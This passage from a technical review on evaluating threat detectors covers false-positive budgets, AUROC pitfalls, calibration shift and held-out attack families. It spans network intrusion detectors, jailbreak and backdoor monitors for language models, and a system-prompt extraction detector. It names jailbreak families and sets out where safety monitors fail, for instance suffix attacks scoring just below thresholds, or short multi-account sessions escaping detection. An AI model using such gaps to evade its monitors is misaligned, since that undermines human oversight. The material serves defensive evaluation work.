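Even perfect detection would raise the last figure only to about two thirds. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit an intrusion detector's usefulness. He also believed, but did not test, that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

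His figures depend on threats being extremely rare, but in some settings they are more common. Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate that harmless files on a network outnumber malicious ones by about 80 to 1. At that ratio, if a detector had a 70% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, nearly half of its alerts would be correct. Antivirus makers still want far lower false-positive rates, at most 0.1% and preferably 0.001%, because a false alarm can also block a program that somebody needs.

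Raising the threshold doesn't always solve the problem of false positives. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes a detector for malicious macros (small programs embedded in Office documents) that repeatedly flagged 58 harmless files critical to a business. Those files scored so high that a threshold above their scores would have let almost every malicious file through.

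### Why AUROC can mislead

Because AUROC ignores the threshold, a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing at the allowed false-positive rate. Suppose every item of a new threat type scores exactly at the 95th percentile of harmless items. A random threat then outscores a random harmless item 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. At a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is at the 99th percentile, above all of these threats, so the detector catches none. Raising the rate to 6% lowers the threshold to the 94th percentile and catches them all, but with a million harmless items a day, it also produces 60,000 false alerts daily.

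Now suppose 90% of a second threat type scores higher than every harmless item, and the other 10% scores just like harmless items. The AUROC is again 0.95 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5), but a detector with a 1% budget catches 90% of this type.

| | AUROC | Detection at 1% | Detection at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All threats at the 95th percentile | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 90% above every harmless item, 10% mixed in with them | 0.95 | 90.1% | 90.6% |

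AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% gets only a hundredth of the weight. Real detectors show the same effect, as with Zaro's port scans, and it also appears when most of the threats are familiar. Nguyen and colleagues compared two malware detectors with AUROCs of 0.984 and 0.998 on millions of files. At a target false-positive rate of 0.001%, the first caught 10% of malware and the second 80%.

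AUROC is still useful for ranking items rather than raising alerts, such as when an analyst is deciding which files to look at first. It can also help a tester find out why a detection rate is low.

### The same threshold on different traffic

The calculations by Bates and colleagues assume that calibration items resemble the items the detector will process in use. When Zaro calibrated on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic from the same recordings, the actual rate was 1.4% to 1.6% against a target of 1%. A change in the kind of traffic can have a much larger effect.

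*SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors, hidden triggers that make a language model misbehave, by measuring how often the model accepts words proposed by a second model. It treats a low acceptance rate as suspicious. For harmless prompts, the average rate was about 0.83 on maths problems but 0.68 on news summaries, because there are many reasonable ways to word a summary. A threshold suited to the maths problems could therefore raise false alarms on ordinary summaries. The acceptance rate was still a useful signal, because triggered prompts had a far lower average rate than harmless prompts of any kind. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found that mixed production traffic increased false alarms 5.4-fold in a monitor that looks for changes in a safety classifier's scores, unless the monitor was recalibrated on representative traffic.

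### Jailbreak detectors at a fixed budget

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) examined the choice of calibration data and the choice of measure together. They tested five detectors on four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of jailbreak prompts.

Four of the detectors use the chat model's internal computations:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious.
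- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's weights would change in response to a prompt, with those of safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for activations associated with refusing a request.
- A linear probe is a logistic regression on activations, like Fomin's detector, trained on MTK's reference prompts.

The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, uses only the text and scores how unpredictable its wording is. The malicious reference prompts for MTK and the probe came from three collections of harmful requests rather than from the twelve jailbreak families, so the test resembles a held-out test for these two detectors.

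The researchers first used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate. MTK's actual rate was close to 5% on other Dolly prompts, but between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model, on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. A service that expected 50,000 false alerts per million harmless prompts would have received up to 272,000.

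With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could have raised the false-positive rate to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and chat model exceeded that. The researchers also recalibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat and got lower false-positive rates, so the small sample does not explain the gap. For MTK and the probe, part of the explanation is that their harmless references also included Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts closely resembled these references and got low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, thresholds set on Dolly produced false-positive rates above the 5% target in 19 of 20 combinations.

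Setting the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's actual false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But its average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2, and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of the detection measured with the Dolly threshold had depended on a false-positive rate far above the stated limit.

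The averages conceal very large differences between families. These are some of MTK's results with the ToxicChat threshold:

| Jailbreak family | Chat model | AUROC | Detection at a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (a template with an added suffix) | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| SAA | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| SAA | Mistral | 0.981 | 100% |
| Zulu (requests translated into Zulu) | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
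| Zulu | Llama-3 | 0.975 | 75.2% |
| AutoDAN (automatically evolved templates) | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | Llama-3 | 0.984 | 95.6% |

On Llama-3, MTK missed 499 of 500 SAA prompts despite an AUROC of 0.918. The published SAA prompts all make the same request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 more with different requests. MTK caught 0.7% of these on Llama-3. When the researchers removed only the suffixes, it caught 96.9%.

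The other internal detectors had similar gaps. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and chat model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts on which the AUROC was at least 0.85 but the detection rate was below 20%. Leaving out SAA reduces the count only to nine.

At a 1% false-alarm budget, the best internal detector, the linear probe on Llama-3, caught an average of 41.6% of jailbreaks across the families. MTK had the highest average AUROC on the same model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%. The comparison at 1% is rough because only about ten prompts scored above each threshold when it was set, and the researchers checked the thresholds on 500 others, where a 1% rate means five false alarms. The internal detectors' actual false-alarm rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%. This imprecision could change the detectors' ranking, but it is unlikely to explain why MTK caught 17.4% at a 1%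 budget and 74.2% at 5%.

### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a low detection rate. In a ranking failure, the detector doesn't score the threats above most harmless items. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09 on SAA, so harmless prompts usually scored higher than attacks. In an operating-point failure, the threats score above most harmless items but below the threshold set by the alert budget. MTK's misses on SAA with Llama-2 and Llama-3 are operating-point failures.

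A developer can't fix a ranking failure by moving the threshold, because catching the threats would mean flagging most harmless items too. The detector needs different training examples or different measurements, or a second detector has to catch the threats it misses. Windowed perplexity, for example, caught every SAA prompt on three of the four chat models at a 1% budget, because the suffixes are such unusual text. It would be a poor replacement for the other detectors, since its average detection rate across all families was at most 17.1%.

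For an operating-point failure, a developer can check how far below the threshold the threats score. MTK on Llama-2 caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a realised false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Much as in the worked example above, the whole family's scores fall in a narrow band. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them all would produce another 22,000 false alerts per million harmless prompts. If that is too many, the developer can try to lower the scores of the unusual harmless prompts that score similarly to the attacks, or send items just below the threshold to a second detector, which also has drawbacks.

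Plotting detection rate against false-positive rate helps with this kind of diagnosis, but the main reported result still has to be measured at the threshold fixed in advance.

### Changing the reference examples

MTK's reference prompts do the work that training examples do in other detectors. At each layer of the chat model, MTK finds the k harmless references closest to a new prompt and computes

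r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)/k

where mⱼ is the number of malicious references that are closer than the j-th harmless one. The result is the average rank of those k harmless references among all the references. If the three nearest harmless references come 1st, 2nd and 3rd, r is 2. If two malicious references are closer than all of them, r is 4. An isolation forest then scores how unusual the series of r values is across the layers.

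A series can be unusual without having many malicious references nearby. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references ahead of their harmless neighbours than ordinary prompts did. To test whether the choice of references caused the misses, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. Each time, they refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold for a 5% budget. The table gives average detection rates over three versions of each set of references.

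| Chat model | SAA, original references | SAA, SAA-like references | Other 11 families, original | Other 11, ordinary replacements | Other 11, SAA-like references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell by about six percentage points. The control changed neither figure much, so the SAA-like references were responsible. On Llama-2, ordinary replacements lowered the other families just as much, so the loss can't be attributed to the SAA-like references. On Mistral, both figures got worse. A developer who adds examples of a missed threat therefore has to retest all the other types, because the alert budget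 is fixed and the new examples also change the scores of harmless items and other threats.

SAA is also no longer an unseen type once the references contain examples built the same way, so the experiment gives no reason to expect the detector to catch the next unfamiliar family.

Even randomly redrawing the reference prompts can change the results. With the test prompts and isolation forest held fixed, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% across draws. The 100% in the earlier table came from the random seed in MTK's published settings. Across 50 seeds, which also changed the test sample and the forest, the median was 30.3%. The published seeds gave the best average AUROC of any run on three chat models and nearly the best on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but a single run with those settings would overstate MTK's performance.

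The study's results are limited to older open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and to attacks that were already public and made no attempt to evade these detectors. Some of the detectors were adapted to models that their developers hadn't used, so the results don't rank the methods fairly. Catching a prompt also doesn't necessarily prevent harm. When the researchers checked 40 responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter test of whether someone could act on them. The researchers make no claim about how well the detectors would handle wholly new jailbreak strategies.

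### What a test report should state

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the realised false-positive rate on traffic like that in deployment, the detection rate for each threat type at a stated budget, and the source of the calibration data. AUROC can accompany these figures but can't replace them. For MTK on Llama-3, such a report might look like this:

| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Alert budget | 5% |
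| Calibration data | About 1,000 harmless user prompts from ToxicChat |
| Realised false-positive rate | 3.2% (16 of 500 other ToxicChat prompts) |
| Detection of AutoDAN | 95.6% of 500 |
| Detection of Zulu | 75.2% of 500 |
| Detection of SAA | 0.2% of 500 |

The full version would list all twelve families. It needs the number of items behind each rate, since 16 false alarms in 500 are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 5%. It should also give the spread over several training runs or sets of reference examples. A reader who saw only the average detection rate of 74.2% would not know that the detector missed almost all of one family.

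## How far detection falls on unseen threat types

Published detection rates on threat families withheld from training vary widely. At a 1% false-positive rate, some detectors catch every item of an unseen family, others catch none, and a single detector can catch all of one unseen family and none of another.

### Six families of network attack

Zaro's study of intrusion detectors gives unusually detailed figures. It is a preprint by a single author, who used an AI assistant to help write the paper and to write and run the code. The code and the results of each run are public.

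The traffic comes from CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection recorded over five days. Other researchers had found systematic errors in how its makers built and labelled the flows, so Zaro used a corrected release. Removing exact duplicates and a few flows with conflicting labels left 1.7 million flows. Two attack families had fewer than 40 flows each, too few to test, so Zaro tested the other six.

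Zaro withheld each of the six in turn and trained four models on the other five: a random forest, XGBoost, an FT-Transformer and a 1D-CNN (a neural network that looks for patterns among neighbouring inputs). Zaro ran every combination five times with different random seeds, which changed the sampled flows, the train-test split and the models' starting values. The table gives average detection rates at the 1% budget.

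| Family left out | Test flows | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, one machine | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Denial of service, many machines | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scans | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet traffic | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
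| Web attacks | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Average of the six | | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

With all six families in training, every model caught at least 99.9% of attacks. That figure is too high, because flows from a single attack session could land in both the training and the test data. When Zaro instead trained three of the models on the earliest 70% of each family and tested them on the rest, they caught between 96.2% and 99.8% of known attacks. Their average detection rates on unseen families also fell, to 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the 1D-CNN. The random split therefore does not explain the large loss on unseen families.

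The table's averages weight every family equally, so 32 web attacks count as much as 5,000 floods. If every flow counts equally instead, XGBoost's average rises from 40.2% to 70.0% and the random forest's from 76.2% to 85.1%, because the floods are numerous and easy to catch. Weighting families equally makes sense for judging detection of new types, since nobody knows how much traffic the next type will produce.

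Some averages are also far from the result of every individual run. The random forest caught between 80.8% and 85.1% of unseen port scans in two runs and between 22.9% and 25.9% in the other three. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four. A developer who trained either model once could have concluded that it detected the new family well or hardly at all, depending on which flows were sampled.

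### The same test on a second network

Zaro repeated the experiment on a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three of the models and three runs each. Detection rates for known attacks were again high, at least 99.9%. The average rates for unseen families were 83.3% for the random forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the 1D-CNN.

The models ranked in the same order in both collections, but several threat families that were hard to detect in one were easier in the other. XGBoost caught 4.2% of unseen password guessing in the first collection and all of it in the second. Its detection of botnet traffic rose from 20.6% to 99.9%. The 1D-CNN caught every flood from many machines in the first collection, but only 40.6% in the second. Port scans remained hard to detect, with rates of 44.5%, 17.9% and 11.2%. A published detection rate for unseen password guessing is therefore weak evidence of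 how well a detector will catch it on another network.

A peer-reviewed 2023 journal paper by Sarhan and colleagues supports the general pattern. They also removed one attack class at a time, using two models and two datasets. Their detectors were also ineffective against only some classes, the ones whose features differed most from those of the other attacks. They measured this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of change needed to turn one distribution into another.

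Sarhan and colleagues also describe an earlier test of Snort, a widely used tool that compares traffic with hand-written rules. Snort detected 17% of 183 attacks that its rules did not cover. Sarhan and colleagues treat this as a baseline for machine-learning detectors, although a fair comparison would also need Snort's false-positive rate.

### How certain an average over six families is

The random forest's average of 76.2% comes from a test with only six new attack families. Each new threat type is a new family, so the small number of families limits how well the average predicts detection of future threats. The 14,642 test flows would give a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points only if they were independent draws from all future attacks.

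The six detection rates were 0.988, 1.000, 0.481, 0.573, 0.940 and 0.588. Their mean is 0.76 and their standard deviation is 0.24. A 95% interval for the mean is

0.76 ± 2.57 × 0.24 / √6 = 0.76 ± 0.25

The multiplier 2.57 comes from the t-distribution, which accounts for estimating the standard deviation from only six values. The interval runs from 0.51 to 1.01. A detection rate can't exceed 1, so the formula is only approximate for so few rates, several of them close to 1. Still, the data are compatible with a detector that catches about half of the average new family and with one that catches nearly everything.

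Five repeated runs don't remove this uncertainty. The random forest's average has a margin of error of about 7.5 points across runs, but that measures how much the result would change if Zaro retrained on the same six families. More runs and more flows per family would make each of the six rates more precise, but the average would still be based on six families.

If new families vary as much as these do, a tester would need about 25 of them to bring the margin down to 10 points. Even 25 would be enough only if the families were a random sample of future attacks. The people who made the dataset chose attacks they knew how to stage, and the two kinds of flood are so similar that they hardly count as independent observations.

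Comparisons between detectors have the same problem. The random forest's average was 36 points higher than XGBoost's. The difference was zero for floods from many machines and 73 points for botnet traffic, which gives a 95% interval of 36 ± 31 points. The random forest is probably better on new families of this kind, but its advantage could be small or very large.

This interval is for the average detection rate across families. Rates for individual families ranged from 48% to 100%, so the rate for a single new threat could fall anywhere in that range or below it.

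### Altered attacks as a substitute

Because new attacks are scarce, some researchers make artificial ones by altering known attacks. Zaro planned to do the same, using withheld attack families only to check that the artificial attacks behaved like new ones. The artificial attacks behaved differently, and that mismatch became the subject of the paper.

To keep the alterations plausible, Zaro allowed changes to only 42 of the 82 features, because an attacker controls what its own machines send and when, but not how the victim replies. The largest change counted in the main comparison roughly doubles a typical feature's value. Zaro used several search procedures to look for the combination of changes that lowered a flow's threat score the most. One procedure adjusted a single feature at a time and kept each change that lowered the score.

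Even after the most effective of these attacks, detection stayed high:

| Model | Known attacks, altered to evade | Families left out of training | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 24 |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 60 |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 25.8% | 65 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | 72 |

A weak search could make a detector look robust when it isn't, so Zaro tested the two tree-based models with an exact method that either finds a successful alteration within the limits or proves that none exists. It applied this method to up to 200 flows per family. At the same limit on changes, at least 99.8% of the flows had no successful alteration. The results for the neural networks still depend on the searches, so a better search might lower them.

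Mixing known families doesn't reproduce a new threat type either. Zaro created hybrids by blending the features of flows from two families, and the four models caught between 70.6% and 94.8% of them. The hybrids' features lie between those of attacks the detector has learned, while an unseen type such as a port scan can fall outside that range.

Across the four models, robustness and detection of unseen families had a rank correlation of 0.60, but with so few models, about one random ordering in five would match at least that well. Both measures ranked the tree-based models above the neural networks, but robustness did not help predict which model within each pair would do better on new families. The two tree-based models were equally robust, yet one caught nearly twice as much of the unseen families as the other.

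### Detectors built for unknown attacks

Zaro's two anomaly detectors, trained only on harmless traffic, had low average detection rates, but their results varied between attack families. The isolation forest caught none of the password guessing, web attacks or floods from many machines, though all four supervised models caught every flood. It caught 61% of port scans, which was better than any supervised model's average. Its weakness is more in the threshold than in the ranking, since its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.97 for every family.

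Zaro also tried a simple open-set detector, which can classify an input as "none of the known classes". The random forest and XGBoost were trained to distinguish the attack families. They raised an alert when the most probable class was an attack family, or when it was "harmless" but with low confidence. The random forest's average on unseen families fell from 76.2% to 67.0%. XGBoost's rose from 40.2% to 52.7%, but almost all of that gain came from the 221 botnet flows.

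The confidence rule added no information beyond a plain threat score, one minus the probability of "harmless", which gave identical detection rates in every run. When the model predicts "harmless", its confidence is the probability it gives to "harmless", so low confidence means a high probability of some attack. Zaro notes that stronger open-set methods exist but did not test them.

Other researchers have reported better results for anomaly detection. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detectors to Detect Intrusions in the Current Threat Landscape* (2020) compared 17 algorithms that learn without labels on 11 datasets. It concludes that supervised detectors are preferable for known attacks and that unsupervised ones are critical against unknown attacks. *Which algorithm can detect unknown attacks?* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2023) compared 47 algorithms on 11 datasets, removing attack categories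 from training in turn. The supervised detectors' performance dropped significantly when unknown attacks appeared. Unsupervised detectors were better at catching unknown attacks, but they raised many false alarms and were clearly worse on known attacks.

The most promising detectors in Zoppi and colleagues' comparison were ensembles of many unsupervised models, built either by training each model on a different resample of the data or by combining a series of weak models. They did slightly worse than supervised detectors on known attacks but better on unknown ones. Zaro's isolation forest is itself a collection of many random trees, but Zaro did not test ensembles of whole anomaly detectors.

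Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Both of the more favourable studies use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four cells of the table of hits and misses:

MCC = (hits × correct passes − false alarms × misses) / √((hits + false alarms)(hits + misses)(correct passes + false alarms)(correct passes + misses))

The MCC is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. In the 2020 study, the best algorithm had an MCC above 0.8 on six of the 11 datasets. A detector with an MCC of 0.8 can still raise many false alarms. If half of the items are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of them and flags 10% of harmless items has an MCC of exactly 0.8, with ten times the false alarms that Zaro allowed. The best algorithm also differed between datasets, and an operator facing an unknown attack can't choose an algorithm after seeing the results.

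Such figures can differ widely. Sarhan and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which an autoencoder had reported accuracies of 75% to 98% on attacks from CIC-IDS2017, but the researchers did not measure its missed attacks or false alarms. Zaro's autoencoder, tested on the corrected version of that dataset, caught an average of 4.6% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The models and data differ somewhat, but a reader can't tell how much of the gap this explains without knowing how many harmless flows the first autoencoder flagged.

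### Near-perfect detection of stolen instructions

The clearest favourable result is for detecting attempts to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developers give it, which may contain trade secrets or security rules. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a detector that looks for such attempts across a whole session.

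AdvGuard first uses a small language model to score each query by itself and block obvious requests for the hidden instructions. It then converts each remaining query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and links it to the most similar earlier query if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rewording one request creates a growing group of linked queries. A statistical test picks out groups with an unusually large total similarity. Finally, a graph neural network, which learns from patterns of connections, decides whether each of these groups looks like an attack. It receives the strength and arrangement of the links, but not the words of the queries.

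Nayan and colleagues withheld each of four attack families from training in turn. The families were a set of extraction prompts from earlier research and the outputs of three automated attack tools, PLeak, LeakAgent and PromptFuzz. Each test used about 2,000 groups, half of them harmless. The detection rate was 99.9% for PLeak and 100% for the other three, with no false alarms. With only about 1,000 harmless groups per test, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

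The whole AdvGuard system did slightly worse in a test that did not deliberately withhold any family. Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from each attack into five streams of harmless queries, with nine harmless queries for every malicious one. Detection rates ranged from 91.1% to 100%, and false-positive rates reached 3.4%. Unseen families should not be easier to detect than attacks in general, so the held-out test was probably easier in some other way. It appears to have given the classifier complete groups of queries, whereas AdvGuard had to assemble the groups from shuffled traffic in the mixed streams.

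The four families also have a lot in common. They generate queries in different ways, but they share a goal and tend to produce many similar attempts. In tests on ordinary conversations mixed with attacks, the first stage alone caught 69% of malicious queries. Adding the statistical test for large groups, which needs no examples of attacks, raised this to about 100%. If an untrained rule catches nearly everything, it isn't surprising that a classifier trained on three families recognises the fourth. The classifier's benefit was a lower false-positive rate, which fell from 6.7% to 3.2% on WildChat conversations.

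This is a strength if attackers have to send many similar queries to succeed. But leaving out one family at a time can't test how AdvGuard handles attacks that don't need to, because all four families send many similar queries. AdvGuard starts to analyse a group only when it contains at least 30 queries, and relies on the first stage until then. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that short sessions, heavily disguised queries and attacks spread over several accounts could escape it. A stronger held-out test would include attacks commissioned to use only a handful of dissimilar queries.

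### A jailbreak detector that trains on no jailbreaks

In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained their detector, Learning to Detect (LoD), on harmless prompts and plainly harmful ones, but on no jailbreaks. Vision-language models accept images as well as text, which gives attackers more ways to disguise a request.

For each layer of the vision-language model, a linear classifier learns to estimate from the activations how likely a prompt is to be harmful. The classifiers were trained on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts with matching images. Together, their estimates form the prompt's profile. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the profiles of 320 harmless prompts, and a large reconstruction error marks a prompt as a possible attack. The profiles of jailbreak prompts typically lay between those of harmless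 and plainly harmful prompts, which suggests that jailbreaks only partly disguise the harmful request.

Liang and colleagues tested LoD on six kinds of jailbreak and three vision-language models. The average AUROC was 0.982 on LLaVA, 0.984 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.971 on CogVLM, higher than for any of the five detectors they compared it with. The detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, which they report in an appendix, are less uniform:

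| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES (manipulated harmful images) | 98.0% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| VAJM (subtly altered images) | 79.7% | 99.5% | 93.8% |
| FC-Attack (requests drawn as flowcharts) | 47.7% | 99.9% | 70.5% |
| JOOD (inputs changed into unfamiliar forms) | 44.3% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| UMK (altered images and text) | 22.3% | 79.0% | 89.5% |
| MML (requests encoded across image and text) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
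| Average | 48.7% | 76.4% | 71.7% |

These are good results for a detector with no jailbreaks in its training data, and on each model the average is higher than the best competing detector's. But LoD caught no MML attacks, although its AUROC on them was between 0.88 and 0.96. MML hides the request in mirrored text and a scrambled list of words, which the model has to put together. In one example Liang and colleagues examined, a harmless request to write code from an image scored higher than an MML attack.

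LoD's failure on MML is therefore an operating-point failure, like the gaps that Tehabsim and colleagues found in jailbreak detectors for text. When Liang and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of harmless prompts, for a false-positive rate of about 10%, LoD's F1 score on MML was 0.955 on LLaVA. A score that high requires a detection rate of at least 91%, whereas LoD detected none of the MML attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

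The exact figures at 1% are uncertain because the harmless prompts came from a held-out set of about 100, so one or two odd prompts could have decided where the threshold fell. With more harmless prompts, the zero detection rates for MML might rise, and the high rates for other attacks might fall.

The harmless test prompts also came from a different collection than the requests behind most of the attacks, so a detector could tell them apart by recognising their source. Liang and colleagues checked one form of this problem by scoring harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics from another collection. These questions scored about as low as the harmless test prompts, so LoD doesn't treat every unfamiliar subject as an attack. A stricter check would use harmless prompts in the same formats as the attacks, such as ordinary flowcharts and mirrored text.

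### Relatedness, test design or method

These results differ partly because some withheld families have close relatives in training. But the families' names are a poor guide to which ones, because how much training on one family helps a detector catch another depends on the model and on which of the two is withheld. In Zaro's first collection, the 1D-CNN and FT-Transformer caught every flood from many machines after training on floods from one machine, but only about 4% of floods from one machine after training on floods from many. The tree-based models caught nearly everything in both tests.

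LoD's plainly harmful training prompts also resemble the jailbreaks in its test, since a jailbreak is often a harmful request in disguise, and the detector has already learned from undisguised requests. Which harmful prompts are used for training seems to matter little. When Liang and colleagues replaced them with a different set, the average AUROC changed by less than 0.015 on every model. An attack whose aim the training prompts didn't cover would be a harder test.

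Test design can change the figures as much as the threat does. Counting flows instead of families adds 30 points to XGBoost's average. LoD has an almost perfect AUROC on LLaVA but misses half of the attacks when detection is measured at 1%. Fomin's tests on prompts from withheld datasets show a smaller drop than most of Zaro's, but Fomin mainly reports AUROC, which fell by 8 to 17 points. Zaro's XGBoost loses only about 3 points of AUROC, although its detection rate falls by 60 points.

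Studies of other kinds of threat may not isolate the effect of novelty. Hashmi and colleagues tested six already trained image detectors, which missed between 26% and almost all of the synthetic images. These results are as bad as any in network traffic, but without a second version of each detector trained on images from the same generators, nobody can tell how much of the failure comes from the generators being new and how much from weak detectors or differences in image processing.

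Detection rates vary widely by method. On the same six families and at the same budget, Zaro's random forest caught 76.2% and the FT-Transformer 22.8%. The choice of measurements may matter more than the choice of model. Zaro's autoencoder and LoD's work on the same principle, but Zaro's reconstructs 82 general traffic statistics, while LoD's reconstructs a profile of how harmful a prompt looks at each layer. When Liang and colleagues gave LoD's autoencoder the raw activations instead of that profile, its performance fell more than with any other change they tried. An unusual harmless flow and an unusual attack can look equally strange in general statistics, whereas the attack is more likely to stand out in a measurement related to harm.

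Adding harmful examples to the second stage didn't consistently improve LoD. When Liang and colleagues trained the autoencoder to reconstruct plainly harmful profiles poorly, AUROC on all three models rose on MML (from 0.88 to 0.99 for CogVLM) but fell on JOOD (from 0.99 to 0.90 for Qwen2.5-VL).

How closely an unseen family resembles the training families probably explains the largest differences, because a single model can go from 4% to 100% between families in one test. The resemblance has to be in the measurements the detector uses, and a tester can only find that out by withholding families and testing the detector on them. AdvGuard's near-perfect result fits this explanation. Its four families all repeat themselves, and repetition is the one thing it measures, so the result should carry over to a fifth family that also repeats itself, but gives little reason to expect the same for one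 that doesn't.

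## Telling graceful degradation from silent failure

A detector that doesn't alert on most items of an unseen threat type may still degrade gracefully if it refers those items to someone who can examine them. The detection rate doesn't show these referrals, so the tester has to count them as well as the alerts.

### Counting silent misses

The tester runs all the held-out items of one threat type through the detector and sorts them into three groups: items that raised an alert, items that the detector referred without an alert, and items that passed with neither. The silent-miss rate is the share in the last group:

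silent-miss rate = items passed without a signal / all items of that threat type

Suppose two detectors each face 1,000 threats of an unseen type.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerted | 400 | 400 |
| Referred | 480 | 30 |
| Passed without a signal | 120 | 570 |
| Silent-miss rate | 12% | 57% |

Detectors A and B both have a detection rate of 40%, so a test that measured only detection rate would rate them equal. But Detector A refers 80% of the threats it fails to alert on, while Detector B refers 5%.

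If a detector has no warning signal, its silent-miss rate is one minus its detection rate. The silent-miss rate for Zaro's XGBoost model on unseen port scans is about 90%.

An item that triggers both an alert and a referral counts as alerted, and a referral counts only if it reaches a person or a second system. The tester has to set the referral rule using harmless items before looking at the unseen threats, for the same reason as with the alert threshold. The silent-miss rate covers only threats that the detector neither alerted on nor referred, so it leaves out referred threats that a reviewer may let through.

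Silent-miss rates are less precise for small families. A rate of 12% measured on 1,000 items has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Zaro's test had only 32 web attacks, so even zero silent misses would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

Many published tests of warning signals measure whether the signal recognises unfamiliar items. Jaeger and colleagues criticise research on out-of-distribution detection for this, because its stated purpose is to catch the classifier's errors. Two signals can flag equally many unfamiliar items and still differ widely in how many errors they catch. Suppose Detector A had a different warning signal, which flagged the 400 threats that had already raised alerts and only 80 of the other 600. Like the original signal, it would flag 480 of the 1,000 unfamiliar items, but the silent-miss rate would be 52% instead of 12%.

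### What the referrals cost

A detector that referred every item for review would have no silent misses, so the silent-miss rate means little without the number of harmless items referred. Suppose Detector A refers 2% of harmless items, on top of the 1% that raise false alerts. At one million harmless items a day, that is 20,000 referrals. If each takes five minutes to review, the work takes about 1,667 hours a day, which would occupy about 208 people on eight-hour shifts.

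If the team can review only half of the referrals and picks them at random, about 240 of the 480 referred threats will go unread. These and the 120 that passed without a signal make about 360 unreviewed threats in 1,000, so Detector A's silent-miss rate in practice would be about 36%.

The organisation could also have spent those hours reviewing more alerts. The fair control is therefore the same detector without its warning signal. The tester lowers this control's alert threshold until it flags as many harmless items as the original detector's alerts and referrals did together. For Detector A, that is 3% of harmless items, so the tester lowers the threshold from the 99th percentile of the calibration scores to the 97th, without retraining the model.

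Suppose the control alerts on 860 of the 1,000 unseen threats. Its silent-miss rate is 14%, so the rate with the warning signal is only two percentage points lower than with a lower threshold. If the control alerts on 500, the difference is 38 points.

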